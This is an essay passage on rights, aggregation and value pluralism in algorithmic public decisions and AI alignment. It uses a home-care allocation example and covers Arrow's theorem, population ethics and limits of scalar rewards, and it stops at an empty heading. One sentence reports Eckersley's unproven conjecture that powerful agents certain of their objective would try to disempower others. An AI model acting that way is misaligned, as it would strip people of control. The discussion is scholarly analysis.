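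Leaving out external preferences, as Dworkin's argument suggests, is more promising. If we count only what each man wants for himself, Prude wants not to read the book and Lewd wants to read it, so having Lewd read it satisfies both. But surveys and records of choices often do not reveal why people prefer what they do, so an agency may struggle to separate personal from external preferences. It would also have to disregard wishes that people sincerely hold, and some external preferences, such as a parent's concern for an adult child, are not obviously meddling.

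Another suggestion is that Prude and Lewd could make a deal. *Lewd and Prude* (2009), on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes a version of the story in which they agree that Prude alone will read the book. If Prude gave up his right voluntarily, nobody has overridden it. But the deal may not last, because once Lewd has handed over the book, Prude would rather leave it unread, and someone would have to make sure he reads it. An agency also cannot treat a deal that people *would* make as one they have made. If software worked out that both men prefer "Prude reads it" and ordered Prude to read, he would not have consented.

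Nozick thought the mistake was to treat a right as a power over society's ranking. If I have a right to choose between living in New York and in Massachusetts, and I choose Massachusetts, society no longer ranks the options in which I live in New York. People exercise their rights first, and any collective choice is among the options that remain. In Sen's example, Lewd therefore reads the book and Prude does not. This removes the cycle, but both men would have preferred that Prude read it and Lewd not, so Nozick gives up unanimity as a standard for the final outcome.

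A follower of Mill could keep unanimity but apply it to general rules. People might all do best under a code that lets everyone choose their own reading, even if some pairs of people would sometimes prefer another result. The right to choose would then depend on the code's effects on welfare.

### What the state owes each person

Much of the public debate about automated decisions compares how different groups fare. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that the COMPAS risk tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether the tool would have been just without this gap. Courts would still have jailed people for crimes they had not yet committed, using scores that defendants could hardly challenge. A defendant might therefore object that the state has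 failed to give him what it owes *any* defendant. An audit that compares error rates between groups cannot detect this failure, because a system that denied everyone a hearing could have equal error rates.

Narayanan reports the argument that jailing people on predicted risk fails to respect them as responsible agents. He thinks the argument deserves more attention than it gets, though he does not claim that the practice is always unjust. In the New York bail study, many released defendants came to court even in the riskiest group, so a judge who jailed the whole group would probably jail many people who would have turned up. The model could reduce that number, but a smaller number does not answer the objection to jailing *anyone* on a prediction.

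Narayanan also worries that choosing an objective can settle moral questions without much debate. Doctors and the public have wanted organ transplants to save as many lives or years of life as possible, but have also thought that some patients have stronger claims than others. He argues that the move to algorithms has favoured maximising lives or years saved, and that the public is largely unaware of this large change in medical ethics.

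In *The Unbearable Likeness of Being*, Teo (2025) draws on human rights law to argue more broadly that officials who optimise cannot help treating individuals as instruments, because they must first reduce people's lives to something a computer can measure. One example is VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the danger to women who report abuse. An outside review found that women without children in the household got lower scores, although the absence of children does not show whether a woman is in imminent danger. Few women got a score high enough for police protection.

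This is a serious failure, but it does not clearly support Teo's claim. VioGén's scores seem to have been a poor measure of danger, and a better measure might have protected more women. Dee's case also fits the charge badly. The agency does not *use* her to help anyone, since Ana, Ben and Cai would get the same 120 hours if she had never applied. Her better complaint is that the agency ignored her claim. People whom a court jails as a precaution can more plausibly say that the state is using them for others' benefit.

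Teo considers the objection that human rights law involves optimising too. Courts often ask whether a restriction on a right is proportionate, which means weighing it against interests such as national security or public health. Teo answers that a democratic state has the legitimacy to do this weighing, whereas the private firms that build most AI systems do not. That is a good reason to stop firms from deciding how rights are weighed, but a public agency acting under a statute could claim the same legitimacy. Teo's stronger point is that people may be unable to know or contest how a system has classified them, and so cannot present the facts that would support their claim.

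### Rights as rules that serve welfare

Utilitarians need not reject rights. Mill held that to have a right is to have something society ought to protect because doing so serves general utility. Hare later separated two levels of moral thinking. On his view, people should follow firm principles in daily life, including respect for rights, because they are often biased, hurried or badly informed. When they have time to reflect, they should judge those principles by their consequences. Hare could therefore say that the official facing the mob should refuse to punish the innocent man, since officials who feel free to frame people will usually do more harm than good.

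According to course notes from Pomona College, Mill would have to favour the social good over individual liberty if protecting liberty were not the best way to promote that good. This defence therefore depends on facts that better prediction could change. If the main reason for having rights is that officials misjudge cases, an accurate system weakens the argument for those rights.

Moving 20 hours from Cai to Dee lowers the total benefit by 10 units if her true gain is 0.4 an hour, as the model estimates, but raises it by 2 units if the model is wrong and her true gain is 1.0. A guarantee for people like Dee would then raise the expected total only if the model made this error in more than five out of six such cases. Few utilitarians would defend the guarantee on that basis alone. A better argument for them is that everyone who might one day need help to wash and eat can feel more secure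 if the help does not depend on a calculation. The agency's figures omit this benefit because they only cover hours of care.

Measuring such benefits can strengthen a right considerably. Narayanan describes a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. People thought even short periods in jail were so harmful that, according to Stevenson and Mayson, no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention. This cost-benefit argument supports almost the same protection as a right not to be jailed on a prediction, but unlike the right, it could fail if a more accurate tool were developed.

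### Are persons as separate as the objection assumes?

*Ethics, Personal Identity, and Ideals of the Person* quotes Rawls's premise that the right principle for governing something depends on the nature of that thing. Derek Parfit questioned what follows from this premise in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that a person's survival over time consists only in physical and psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, and that no deeper fact makes someone the same person at 20 and at 70. If so, the boundary between two lives is less deep than most people believe, and Parfit thought this made it more defensible to give less weight to how benefits are distributed between lives.

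Parfit saw that the argument could also lead us to worry about fairness between the stages of a single life, instead of treating society like one person. The connections between a child and the old person the child becomes may be weak, so we might doubt whether a benefit at 70 makes up for suffering at 7. Parfit's view also does not help Dee today, because she has no connections to Ana that would let her remember or look forward to Ana's care.

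### One violation to prevent five

In the mob example, the hardest question for Nozick is why an official may not violate one right to prevent five equally serious violations, if it is so important that nobody violates rights. Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* notes that refusing would be irrational if rights were based on a goal, such as minimising the number of innocent deaths, but Nozick denies that they are. In his view, rights limit what the official himself may do and don't require him to prevent every killing by others, so he never faces conflicting requirements.

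This makes Nozick's position consistent but does not explain why anyone should accept it. The five potential victims are also separate people, each with only one life. Frances Kamm answers that if it were permissible to kill one person to save five, all six would have the lower moral status of beings whom others may sacrifice, and rescuing the five would not restore their higher status. Critics reply that people might equally value being the kind of beings whom others must save. Both arguments rest on judgements about status that a utilitarian may not share.

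Public agencies face a different version of the problem, because they are often responsible for violations whichever option they choose. Suppose a welfare office wrongly accuses five people in every thousand of fraud when staff check the claims, and one in every thousand when it uses software. The office does not know in advance who the innocent people are. It can't defend the manual checks by citing a rule about its own conduct, since it would make false accusations either way. If both methods give people the same chance to answer the charge, even a firm believer in side constraints has good reason to choose the one that wrongs fewer people. But if the software makes fewer mistakes only because the office has stopped hearing people's explanations, the office cannot use the lower total to justify refusing to hear them.

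## The objection that no single ranking of values is acceptable to all

A welfare office that makes fewer false accusations does better by almost anyone's standard. The home-care agency has a harder problem, because its clients may disagree about what doing better means. If the agency measures success by hospital admissions avoided, Dee gets no hours beyond any she has a right to, but she gets 40 if it measures success by relief from pain.

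Critics give three reasons why officials should not settle such questions with one ranking of values for everybody. Values may have no common scale, reasonable people may reject the scale that officials choose, and a society that acts on one ranking may lose the ability to find out that the ranking was wrong.

### Values without a common scale

Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that genuine values such as liberty and equality conflict, so people often have to give up some of one to get more of another. An agency could still combine such values into a single objective if it knew the rate at which to trade one for another. The philosopher Joseph Raz made the stronger claim that sometimes no such rate exists. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he calls two options *incommensurable* when neither is better and they are not equally good.

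The main evidence for this is the small-improvement argument. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who can stay in a democracy, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Suppose she thinks it over carefully and judges neither option better.

1. Assume that the two options are exactly equal in value.
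2. The new country now offers her an extra £100 a year, which makes moving slightly better than it was.
3. Anything better than one of two equal options is also better than the other, so moving should now be better than staying.
4. She still does not think it is, because £100 is far too little to settle a choice between security and political freedom.
5. If her judgement is right, the options were not equal to begin with.

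No single score can represent her view, because any two scores are either equal or rank one option above the other. If staying and moving both score 70, adding 0.1 to the score for moving puts it ahead.

One reply is that one option really is better and the person choosing cannot tell which. Another, associated with the philosopher John Broome, is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so some cases have no definite answer. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), answers the first reply with cases such as which of two drinks tastes better to you, where it is hard to see what fact you could be missing. She thinks such options can still be compared because they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. If so, officials can still compare pain relief with admissions and give reasons for a choice, but a score would be more precise than the values are.

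A person with gaps in her ranking seems open to exploitation. She might swap the improved offer for staying, then swap staying for the original offer, and end up £100 a year worse off. She can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rationality does not require a complete ranking, and cite experiments that found gaps in people's preferences. This is a problem for Harsanyi's theorem, whose first premise is that each person can rank all the options.

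Still, the agency has to share out the hours somehow. If relieving pain and avoiding admissions are on a par as goals, officials who choose to prioritize avoiding admissions have made no mistake about value. Critics need an argument about authority to show that the officials wrong Dee by acting on that choice.

### Disagreement among reasonable people

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that reasonable people go on disagreeing about how to live because the evidence is complicated and they weigh the same considerations differently, in ways shaped by their experience of life. He concluded that a state uses its power legitimately only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens could reasonably be expected to endorse. If an official tells Dee that admissions matter most according to the true morality, she can accept that reason only by abandoning her own outlook.

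Rawls's test is what people could reasonably accept, so a client cannot veto a ranking merely by being dissatisfied with it. He applied the test mainly to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice. He counted a social minimum covering basic needs among those essentials, so Dee's claim to help with washing and eating probably falls under the test. The agency could leave the division of the remaining hours to ordinary politics.

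Raz rejected this approach, although he believed in incommensurable values. He thought governments should promote what is really valuable, and that Rawls could not recommend principles of justice without claiming they were true. Other critics point out that reasonable people also disagree about Rawls's test. Rawls's followers can reply that a "reasonable" person is by definition willing to live on terms others could accept, but the more people that definition excludes, the less disagreement the theory has to deal with.

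Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied Rawls's argument to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the right goals or values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argues that the central task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can regard as fair. Even someone who had discovered the true moral theory could probably not persuade everyone else by evidence and reasoning, so building it into a powerful system would impose it on those who remained unconvinced. He also doubts that engineers can perfect the technology first and choose the values later, because systems that learn by maximising a reward suit theories that maximise a good, such as utilitarianism, better than theories based on rights.

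Gabriel considers several fair ways to choose, including looking for an *overlapping consensus*, a set of principles that people support for different reasons. Human rights are his main candidate. Most cultures accept some protection from violence, but rights to goods such as health care, which matter most to Dee, have less support. Agreement can also be shallow. A review he cites of 84 documents on AI ethics found convergence on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but wide differences over what they meant. Companies wrote the largest share of the documents, and few came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia.

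Gabriel also considers Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, which asks what principles people would choose if they did not know their own position or moral beliefs. He thinks they might give priority to the worst off. But Harsanyi used a similar device to support a sum that weights everyone equally, assuming that each chooser is equally likely to be anyone. Someone who might turn out to be Dee would therefore choose differently depending on how cautious we assume choosers are, and that is part of what people disagree about.

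A third possibility is to combine people's views by voting or some other formula, with public discussion. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that AI systems should follow whatever principles a fair process produces. In their view, following a user's intentions, or being "helpful, honest and harmless", gives a system too little guidance when several parties are affected, and fails to justify the system to those people. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel adds that in some settings AI systems must also support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst off. A system chosen by a fair vote could therefore still be unjust if it left Dee without basic care.

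### How one ranking can hide its own mistakes

As a utilitarian, Mill did not object in principle to a single ultimate standard. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that people should be free to dissent because the accepted view may be false or only partly true, and because people forget the reasons for a view that nobody challenges. He extended this argument to ways of life, arguing that people discover which ones are good partly by trying different ones, which he called "experiments in living".

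A single-objective system can cut off such trials by acting on a wrong estimate. If the agency wrongly estimates that Dee gains only 0.4 from each hour of care, it gives her none and never finds out how much care would have helped her. Courts similarly cannot observe what the defendants they jail would have done if released. An agency seeking the largest long-run total can correct for this by giving some hours at random and measuring the results.

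Random trials do not help if the objective is wrong. Suppose care greatly reduces Dee's pain but does not keep her out of hospital. An agency that measures only admissions will run the trial, find almost no benefit and become more confident in its mistake. A neighbouring agency that measured pain would notice the benefit. Mill's argument is therefore strongest against many agencies adopting the same objective, since a single town's unusual objective is itself an experiment.

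Variety harms the people who live in the town with the worse policy. Comparing towns requires some standard, and residents who disagree about values may disagree about which town did better. The argument is strongest where the results would disturb people on all sides, such as severe pain that nobody had recorded.

Officials also have to hear about such results. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) gives the example of predictive policing, where the communities most affected have the least chance to correct the system. He argues that institutions must let affected people contest a system's objectives as well as its individual outputs. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, even where everyone agrees on it, because past societies accepted serious injustices and ours may too.

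### What Arrow's theorem rules out

An agency could ask its clients to rank the possible objectives and combine their answers. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cai respond as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | Fewer admissions | Less pain | More independence |
| **Ben** | Less pain | More independence | Fewer admissions |
| **Cai** | More independence | Fewer admissions | Less pain |

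Two of the three people prefer fewer admissions to less pain, two prefer less pain to more independence, and two prefer more independence to fewer admissions. Majority preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each person's own ranking is consistent.

In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is not special to majority voting. His theorem concerns any rule that turns the rankings of two or more people into a ranking for society, when there are at least three options. Everyone's ranking, including society's, must cover every pair of options, with ties allowed, and must not go round in circles. In its standard form, the theorem says that no rule can meet all four of these conditions, the first two of which also appear in Sen's paradox:

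1. The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. The rule respects unanimity.
3. Society's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
4. There is no dictator, a person whose preference between any two options always becomes society's.

Most practical methods give up the third condition. Suppose five clients give 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their third, a method called the Borda count. Three rank admissions first, pain second and independence third. Two rank pain first, independence second and admissions third. Pain wins by 7 points to 6 for admissions. If those two clients move independence to last place, admissions wins by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about admissions and pain. (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that the usual way of training language models on many people's preferences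 is equivalent to this method.)

Majority voting can combine many groups' rankings without a cycle, so the theorem does not make every vote incoherent. The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings alone, so it does not show that benefits cannot be summed. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen showed that measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another does not avoid the impossibility if nobody can compare one person's gains or level of welfare with another's. Rules that use such comparisons can avoid it.

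Suppose a proposal would take 20 hours from Cai and give 10 each to Ana and Ben. Ana and Ben favour it and Cai opposes it, and their rankings are the same whether Cai would barely notice the loss or would be unable to wash. An agency that can compare gains and losses between people can choose the option with the largest total, while one that can compare their levels of welfare can give priority to the worst-off person. Both rules satisfy the natural counterparts of Arrow's conditions.

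Supporters of a single objective can therefore accept Arrow's theorem. But they need a defensible way to compare people's welfare, and they have to justify maximising the sum of welfare rather than favouring the worst off, a choice the theorem does not settle.

### Eckersley's argument from population ethics

Better information cannot remove every impossibility of this kind. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks AI systems may escape Arrow's theorem, in part because they could compare people's preferences. He is more troubled by results in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved many of these results. The figures below illustrate one, using a welfare scale on which any life above zero is worth living.

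| Population | People and their welfare |
|---|---|
| **A** | 100 people at 90 |
| **B** | The same 100 people at 91, plus 9,900 others at 1 |
| **C** | 10,000 people at 2 |
| **D** | 10,000 people at 3 |

B seems no worse than A, since everyone in A gains and the additional people have lives worth living. C seems at least as good as B, because it is perfectly equal and has a higher total, 20,000 against 19,000. D is better than C because everyone is better off. But many people think that A, with its excellent lives, is at least as good as D, where everyone's life is barely worth living. These four judgements form a circle, so no complete and consistent ranking can satisfy all four.

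A *utility function*, which gives every outcome a score, produces such a ranking. Eckersley argues that it would be irresponsible to build one answer into a powerful system while people are so uncertain and divided about which judgement to give up. Learning the function from human feedback would not help if the result was still a complete ranking.

He proposes that high-stakes systems represent uncertainty about what is better. A system could leave some pairs unranked, but it would have to do so for at least two of the four pairs in the circle, because accepting any three of the judgements implies a ranking of the fourth pair. Or it could assign probabilities to different rankings. Each possible ranking breaks at least one of the four judgements, so the judgements' probabilities of being broken add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a circle of *n* judgements,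 at least one must be 1/*n* or more.

Eckersley accepts that it is unclear how a system should act when its objectives conflict. It could do nothing, ask a person or choose at random, but none of these is ideal. A system that averaged the scores from different moral theories would again have a single ranking. He conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents certain of their objective will nearly always try to disempower others, and that uncertain agents will not unless others threaten many objectives.

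His argument applies best to systems that affect how many people will live. He includes some medical allocation among these because it can change lifespans and fertility. The argument has little bearing on how to divide 120 hours among four people who already exist.

### Negotiated standards instead of aggregate preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject humanity's combined preferences as a target for AI even where nobody's existence is at stake. One reason is that recorded preferences may not measure what matters. If users say they would enjoy a program that generates copyrighted stories, that does not show they think such a program would be right, all things considered. A majority judging what is harmful can also miss insults that only a minority recognises.

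Their other objections are practical. No computer could work out everyone's preferences and then plan the world's production to satisfy them. Companies and states that build AI also have their own interests, so a project to serve everyone impartially would probably concentrate power and serve its creators' values instead. These objections apply to a single system planning for all of humanity, and a local agency with a fixed budget largely avoids them.

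They propose instead that the people affected negotiate standards for each kind of system, such as traffic rules for self-driving cars and norms of good assistance for chatbots. People can agree on such standards without sharing a scale of value. If they cannot agree, developers could use the standards people *would* agree to, or let each party run its own system where this does little harm to others.

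These answers work better for chatbots than for public agencies. Two people can use assistants with different values, but an hour of care that goes to Cai cannot also go to Dee. Hypothetical agreement is also not consent, as the case of Prude and Lewd showed. Still, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are probably right that people will agree more easily on a few standards, such as a minimum amount of care for anyone who cannot eat unaided, than on a complete ranking of outcomes.

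### Kazeev and Phan's fixed floor

Negotiation may also produce bad standards, because parties who hold harmful values may write them into the agreement. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that pluralism is dangerous as the main directive for AI because many widely held values are harmful. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in a given month, and a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said accepting a bribe at work was never justifiable. A system that copied local opinion would help people continue such practices.

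Some of their evidence does not fully support this claim. Most Europeans in one survey agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but people can believe this without approving of it. Still, the argument depends only on some popular values being seriously harmful, which is hard to deny.

Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard that no local preference may override. A system should pursue competence, meaning it solves the user's actual problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It may not tell a patient a comforting lie, even if the lie would improve her health. Beyond this minimum, they welcome pluralism on questions such as individualism versus collectivism or growth versus conservation.

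They accept that their defence of the floor comes from a particular tradition, but deny that this makes it just another set of preferences. Each part can be checked against something other than public opinion: accuracy against reality, competence against results, honesty against the system's own estimates, and lawfulness against whether rules are applied predictably. They also argue that almost any goal is easier to achieve where these standards are met.

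An external test can show whether a statement is true, but not whether truth should take priority over a patient's recovery. A utilitarian might permit the comforting lie, so the absolute ban on it reflects a contested ranking of values. Competence also has to be judged against a goal, which Kazeev and Phan let the user set. They treat the choice between contested goals as a matter for pluralism. A public agency serves many people with different goals, so the floor does not settle the main dispute over its decisions.

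Lawfulness is the least secure part of the proposed floor. The floor's proponents acknowledge that physical punishment of children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions and that 67 countries criminalise same-sex relations. They answer that by lawfulness they mean the predictable application of rules, not obedience to every statute. But a state can apply a cruel law predictably. To exclude such laws, they need a view about what children and minorities are owed, which is the kind of substantive value the floor was supposed to do without.

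People also have to interpret any floor. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites findings that in a substantial share of the comparisons used to train AI systems, the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) argues that the people who make these comparisons have too much unexamined freedom to decide which principle comes first. Kazeev and Phan also make such choices. They would let a system write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial, and they admit that how strictly to enforce honesty depends partly on what users will tolerate.

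The floor can be legitimate under Rawls's test even though people contest it, because the test is whether they could reasonably accept it. Accuracy and honesty plausibly pass, since Dee and Ana both need truthful estimates whatever else they value. But the agency would still have to decide whether to count admissions or pain, even if it estimated every benefit correctly, published its method and obeyed the law.

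## Whether rights and several values can be written into the objective

People have asked the home-care agency to respect Dee's legal claim to 20 hours and the clients' disagreement about whether to count hospital admissions or pain, but its total leaves out both. People who favour maximising often reply that the agency can include them by counting a violated right as a loss and giving points for pain relief as well as for avoided admissions.

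Designers can nearly always find some objective that picks a decision they already think is right. It is much harder to find one that still picks the right decision when the facts change, when nobody is sure who has a right to what, or when rights conflict.

### Turning duties into outcomes

Philosophers call the general method *consequentializing*. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, describes it as taking whatever a moral theory says makes acts right or wrong and using it to rank outcomes. If a theory forbids breaking promises, its consequentialist counterpart ranks outcomes that contain a broken promise below those that don't, and requires people to bring about the highest-ranked outcome they can. The two theories then recommend the same acts. Portmore argues that this works for any plausible moral theory.

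*Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes James Dreier's method for handling absolute prohibitions. It gives violations a *lexically prior* negative weight, so avoiding them comes before everything else. The agency would first minimise the shortfall in people's entitlements and then maximise benefit. Dee and Cai would each get 20 hours, as they do under the constraint.

Side constraints forbid one violation even to prevent several others. To represent them, supporters of the method usually give each person a separate ranking, in which that person's own violations count as worse than other people's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*. This may not be enough for a public agency, which is responsible for every client's entitlement. If its objective counts all its own violations equally, the agency should wrongly cut Dee's hours whenever this would keep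 it from wrongly cutting two other people's hours next month. To rule that out, the ranking would also have to change over time, which S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes as part of the method.

Brown thinks that people with separate rankings are no longer maximising one thing. He defines consequentialism as choosing whatever comes highest in a single complete ranking of outcomes, and proves that this excludes three familiar kinds of theory: those that give different people different aims, like Nozick's; those that hold that a person can face a choice in which every option is wrong; and those that let the verdict on two options depend on what else is available. An example of the third kind is a rule that accepts any plan with at least 80% of the best available total. If the options score 120, 100 and 80, the minimum is 96, so 100 passes and 80 fails.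 If a plan scoring 60 replaces the one scoring 120, the minimum falls to 80 and both pass. A fixed ranking can't put 80 below 100 in the first case and level with it in the second.

In *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022), Paul Hurley goes further, arguing that even Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics resist the method. But many rights can be translated, and some people take this as an argument for maximising. The online post *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* presents the argument that consequentialists can account for rights and duties, whereas theories of rights cannot account for the importance of consequences. However, a translation does not show which theory is correct, because translation also works in the other direction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a Kantian could say that an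 act shows proper respect for humanity exactly when it maximises happiness, and would then agree with every utilitarian verdict.

Writing rights into the objective may also get the explanation backwards. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross held that if a broken promise is bad, this is only because breaking promises is wrong. Similarly, the agency knows to count Dee's missing hours as a special loss only because a statute entitles her to them, so somebody has to settle what she is owed before anyone can write it into the objective.

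### What a single reward can express

Machine learning has its own version of the optimiser's claim. In *reinforcement learning*, a system receives a number called a *reward* after each action and learns to make the expected total as large as possible. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising this expected total. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is Enough* (2021) and claimed that maximising reward could account for intelligence and all its abilities. They treated methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues dispute this in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021).

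In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identify which goals the hypothesis covers. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over them. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express such a goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. Four are the expected-utility axioms that Harsanyi also relied on. The fifth requires that putting the same event before two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on the event.

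Some ordinary goals fail this test. Suppose two clients, Eve and Finn, are in the same position, and the agency may approve both or refuse both but may not treat them differently. Engineers set a separate reward for each decision, so that approving both earns 10 points in total and refusing both also earns 10. The two unequal results combine the same four decisions in different pairs, so their scores also add up to 20. At least one of them therefore earns 10 or more, and the system has no reason to avoid it.

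*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by David Abel and colleagues, proved that some tasks have this problem and gave efficient methods for detecting them. One of their examples has the same structure as the case of Eve and Finn. Bowling and colleagues show that this example breaks the condition about time. Engineers can fix the problem by letting the system keep a record of how it decided the first case. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that designers have many more options when rewards can depend on more than the latest step.

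The limits are tighter when there are several goals. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a result much like Harsanyi's theorem. A single reward can rank all policies in the same order as a rule for combining several goals only if that rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, a single reward cannot express a rule that judges each policy by the goal it serves worst, or one that, like Dee's guarantee, secures a minimum of one goal and then maximises another.

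These proofs concern how a reward ranks all policies, including poor ones. Skalse and Abate note that if only the top of the ranking matters, then for any policy that always responds to the same situation in the same way, some reward makes it the best. So a designer who already knows what the system should do can write a reward for it. But people use these methods because they do not know the best policy in advance, and in complicated settings the system usually finds only a fairly good one, so it matters how the reward ranks imperfect policies.

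Some instructions are about what is possible as well as what happens. Skalse and Abate's example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which a single reward typically cannot express. A right of appeal is similar because Dee has it if she could appeal, whether or not she ever does. An objective that counts successful appeals would give the same score, zero, to a system where nobody wants to appeal and to one where nobody can.

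### A price for Dee's hours

The agency's weekly allocation is a single decision, so the results about rewards over time do not restrict it, and the designers can use any formula. The simplest way to include Dee's right is to subtract a penalty for each hour she falls short of 20.

Giving Dee an hour reduces total benefit least if the hour comes from Cai, and the loss is then 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 units. If the penalty is below 0.5, the agency does better to accept it and give Dee nothing. If the penalty is above 0.5, she gets all 20 hours, and at exactly 0.5 the plans tie. If every benefit figure doubles, the loss becomes 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0, so the threshold for the penalty also rises to 1.0.

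| Penalty per missing hour | Benefit figures | Score if Dee gets 0 | Score if Dee gets 20 | Hours for Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Original | 116 − 8 = 108 | 106 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Original | 116 − 12 = 104 | 106 | 20 |
| 0.6 | Doubled | 232 − 12 = 220 | 212 | 0 |
| 1.2 | Doubled | 232 − 24 = 208 | 212 | 20 |

A constraint gives Dee at least 20 hours in every row.

The figures might double because the agency starts counting benefit over two years instead of one. Dee would then lose her hours only because the units changed, and a careful designer would prevent this by doubling the penalty too. But the figures might also double because care has become twice as effective. The designer then has to decide whether Dee's claim should weaken when other people have more to gain. A utilitarian would say it should, whereas on Dworkin's view a right is supposed to withstand an ordinary increase in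 other people's benefits.

Other people's circumstances can also undo the protection. With the original figures, a penalty of 0.55 is enough to protect Dee. If a fifth person applies who gains 1.3 an hour, the best plan gives 40 hours each to the newcomer, Ana and Ben. Moving an hour from Ana or Ben to Dee then lowers the total gain by 0.6, which is more than the penalty, so Dee loses her protection although nothing about her has changed.

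A penalty fixes how much the agency will give up for each of Dee's hours and lets the number of hours vary, while a constraint fixes the number of hours and lets the amount given up vary. The two are easy to confuse because officials who know every figure exactly can choose a penalty that gives the same result as the constraint. The results differ when a figure changes or turns out to be wrong.

The constraint is not always the better choice, because the agency must honour it however much Cai or anyone else loses. A very high penalty is a possible compromise. With a penalty of 10 units per missing hour, Dee keeps her 20 hours unless an hour would do someone else more than 10.4 units of good. This resembles the exception Dworkin allows for urgent goals. But someone has to justify the figure of 10, which neither the statute nor the benefit estimates supply.

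### Rights under risk

Officials seldom know for certain whether a decision violates a right. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, discuss a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. We can save them only by shooting him, but we cannot tell whether he means to kill them or is innocent. An absolute ban on killing the innocent would forbid almost every use of force if it applied whenever there was any chance of innocence, and almost none if it applied only when we were certain of innocence. The obvious compromise is to set a maximum acceptable risk that the person killed is innocent.

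Suppose a rule allows the agency to cut a client's hours only if there is at most a 5% chance that the cut violates an entitlement. For each of two clients the chance is 4%, and the two outcomes are independent. The rule allows each cut on its own. But the chance that at least one of them violates an entitlement is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 7.84%, so the rule forbids making both cuts if officials treat them as one act.

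Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2019), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that rights protect individuals, and a pair of people is not another individual with its own rights. Each client faces a 4% risk, so on this view the agency may make both cuts. This reply is natural for anyone who takes the separateness of persons seriously.

The agency's limit on risk does not settle how to treat repeated decisions about the same person. If software reviews Dee's hours every week with an independent 4% chance of a wrongful cut, the chance of at least one in a year is 88%. The agency stays within the limit if it considers each week separately but far exceeds it if it considers the whole year. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, similarly objects that when people ignore improbable outcomes, their decisions depend on how they describe the situation. They also become indifferent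 between a small risk and a much smaller one, as the agency's rule makes risks of 4.9% and 0.1% equally acceptable.

At a large enough scale, some violations are practically certain. If an agency makes a million such cuts at a risk of 4% each, it should expect about 40,000 wrongful ones. Even at a risk of one in 100,000, it should expect ten, and the chance of none is less than 1 in 20,000. A rule against any programme that is sure to violate someone's rights would therefore forbid every large programme, including those run by human caseworkers. On Aboodi and colleagues' view, the agency can go ahead because no single client faces too high a risk. Yet it would be strange for officials not to care whether there were 40,000 wrongful cuts or ten, and caring about that difference means comparing totals.

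Penalties handle risk more smoothly, since two 4% risks of equally serious violations count for twice as much as one, however officials group the decisions. The philosopher Seth Lazar, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, rejects consequentialism but consequentializes his own theory so that he can apply decision theory when information is imperfect. The penalty has to be finite, though. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* represents an absolute ban as, roughly, an infinite penalty, which would make a 0.1% chance of a violation as bad as a certain one and leave the agency hardly able to do anything.

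### Conflicts and coin tosses

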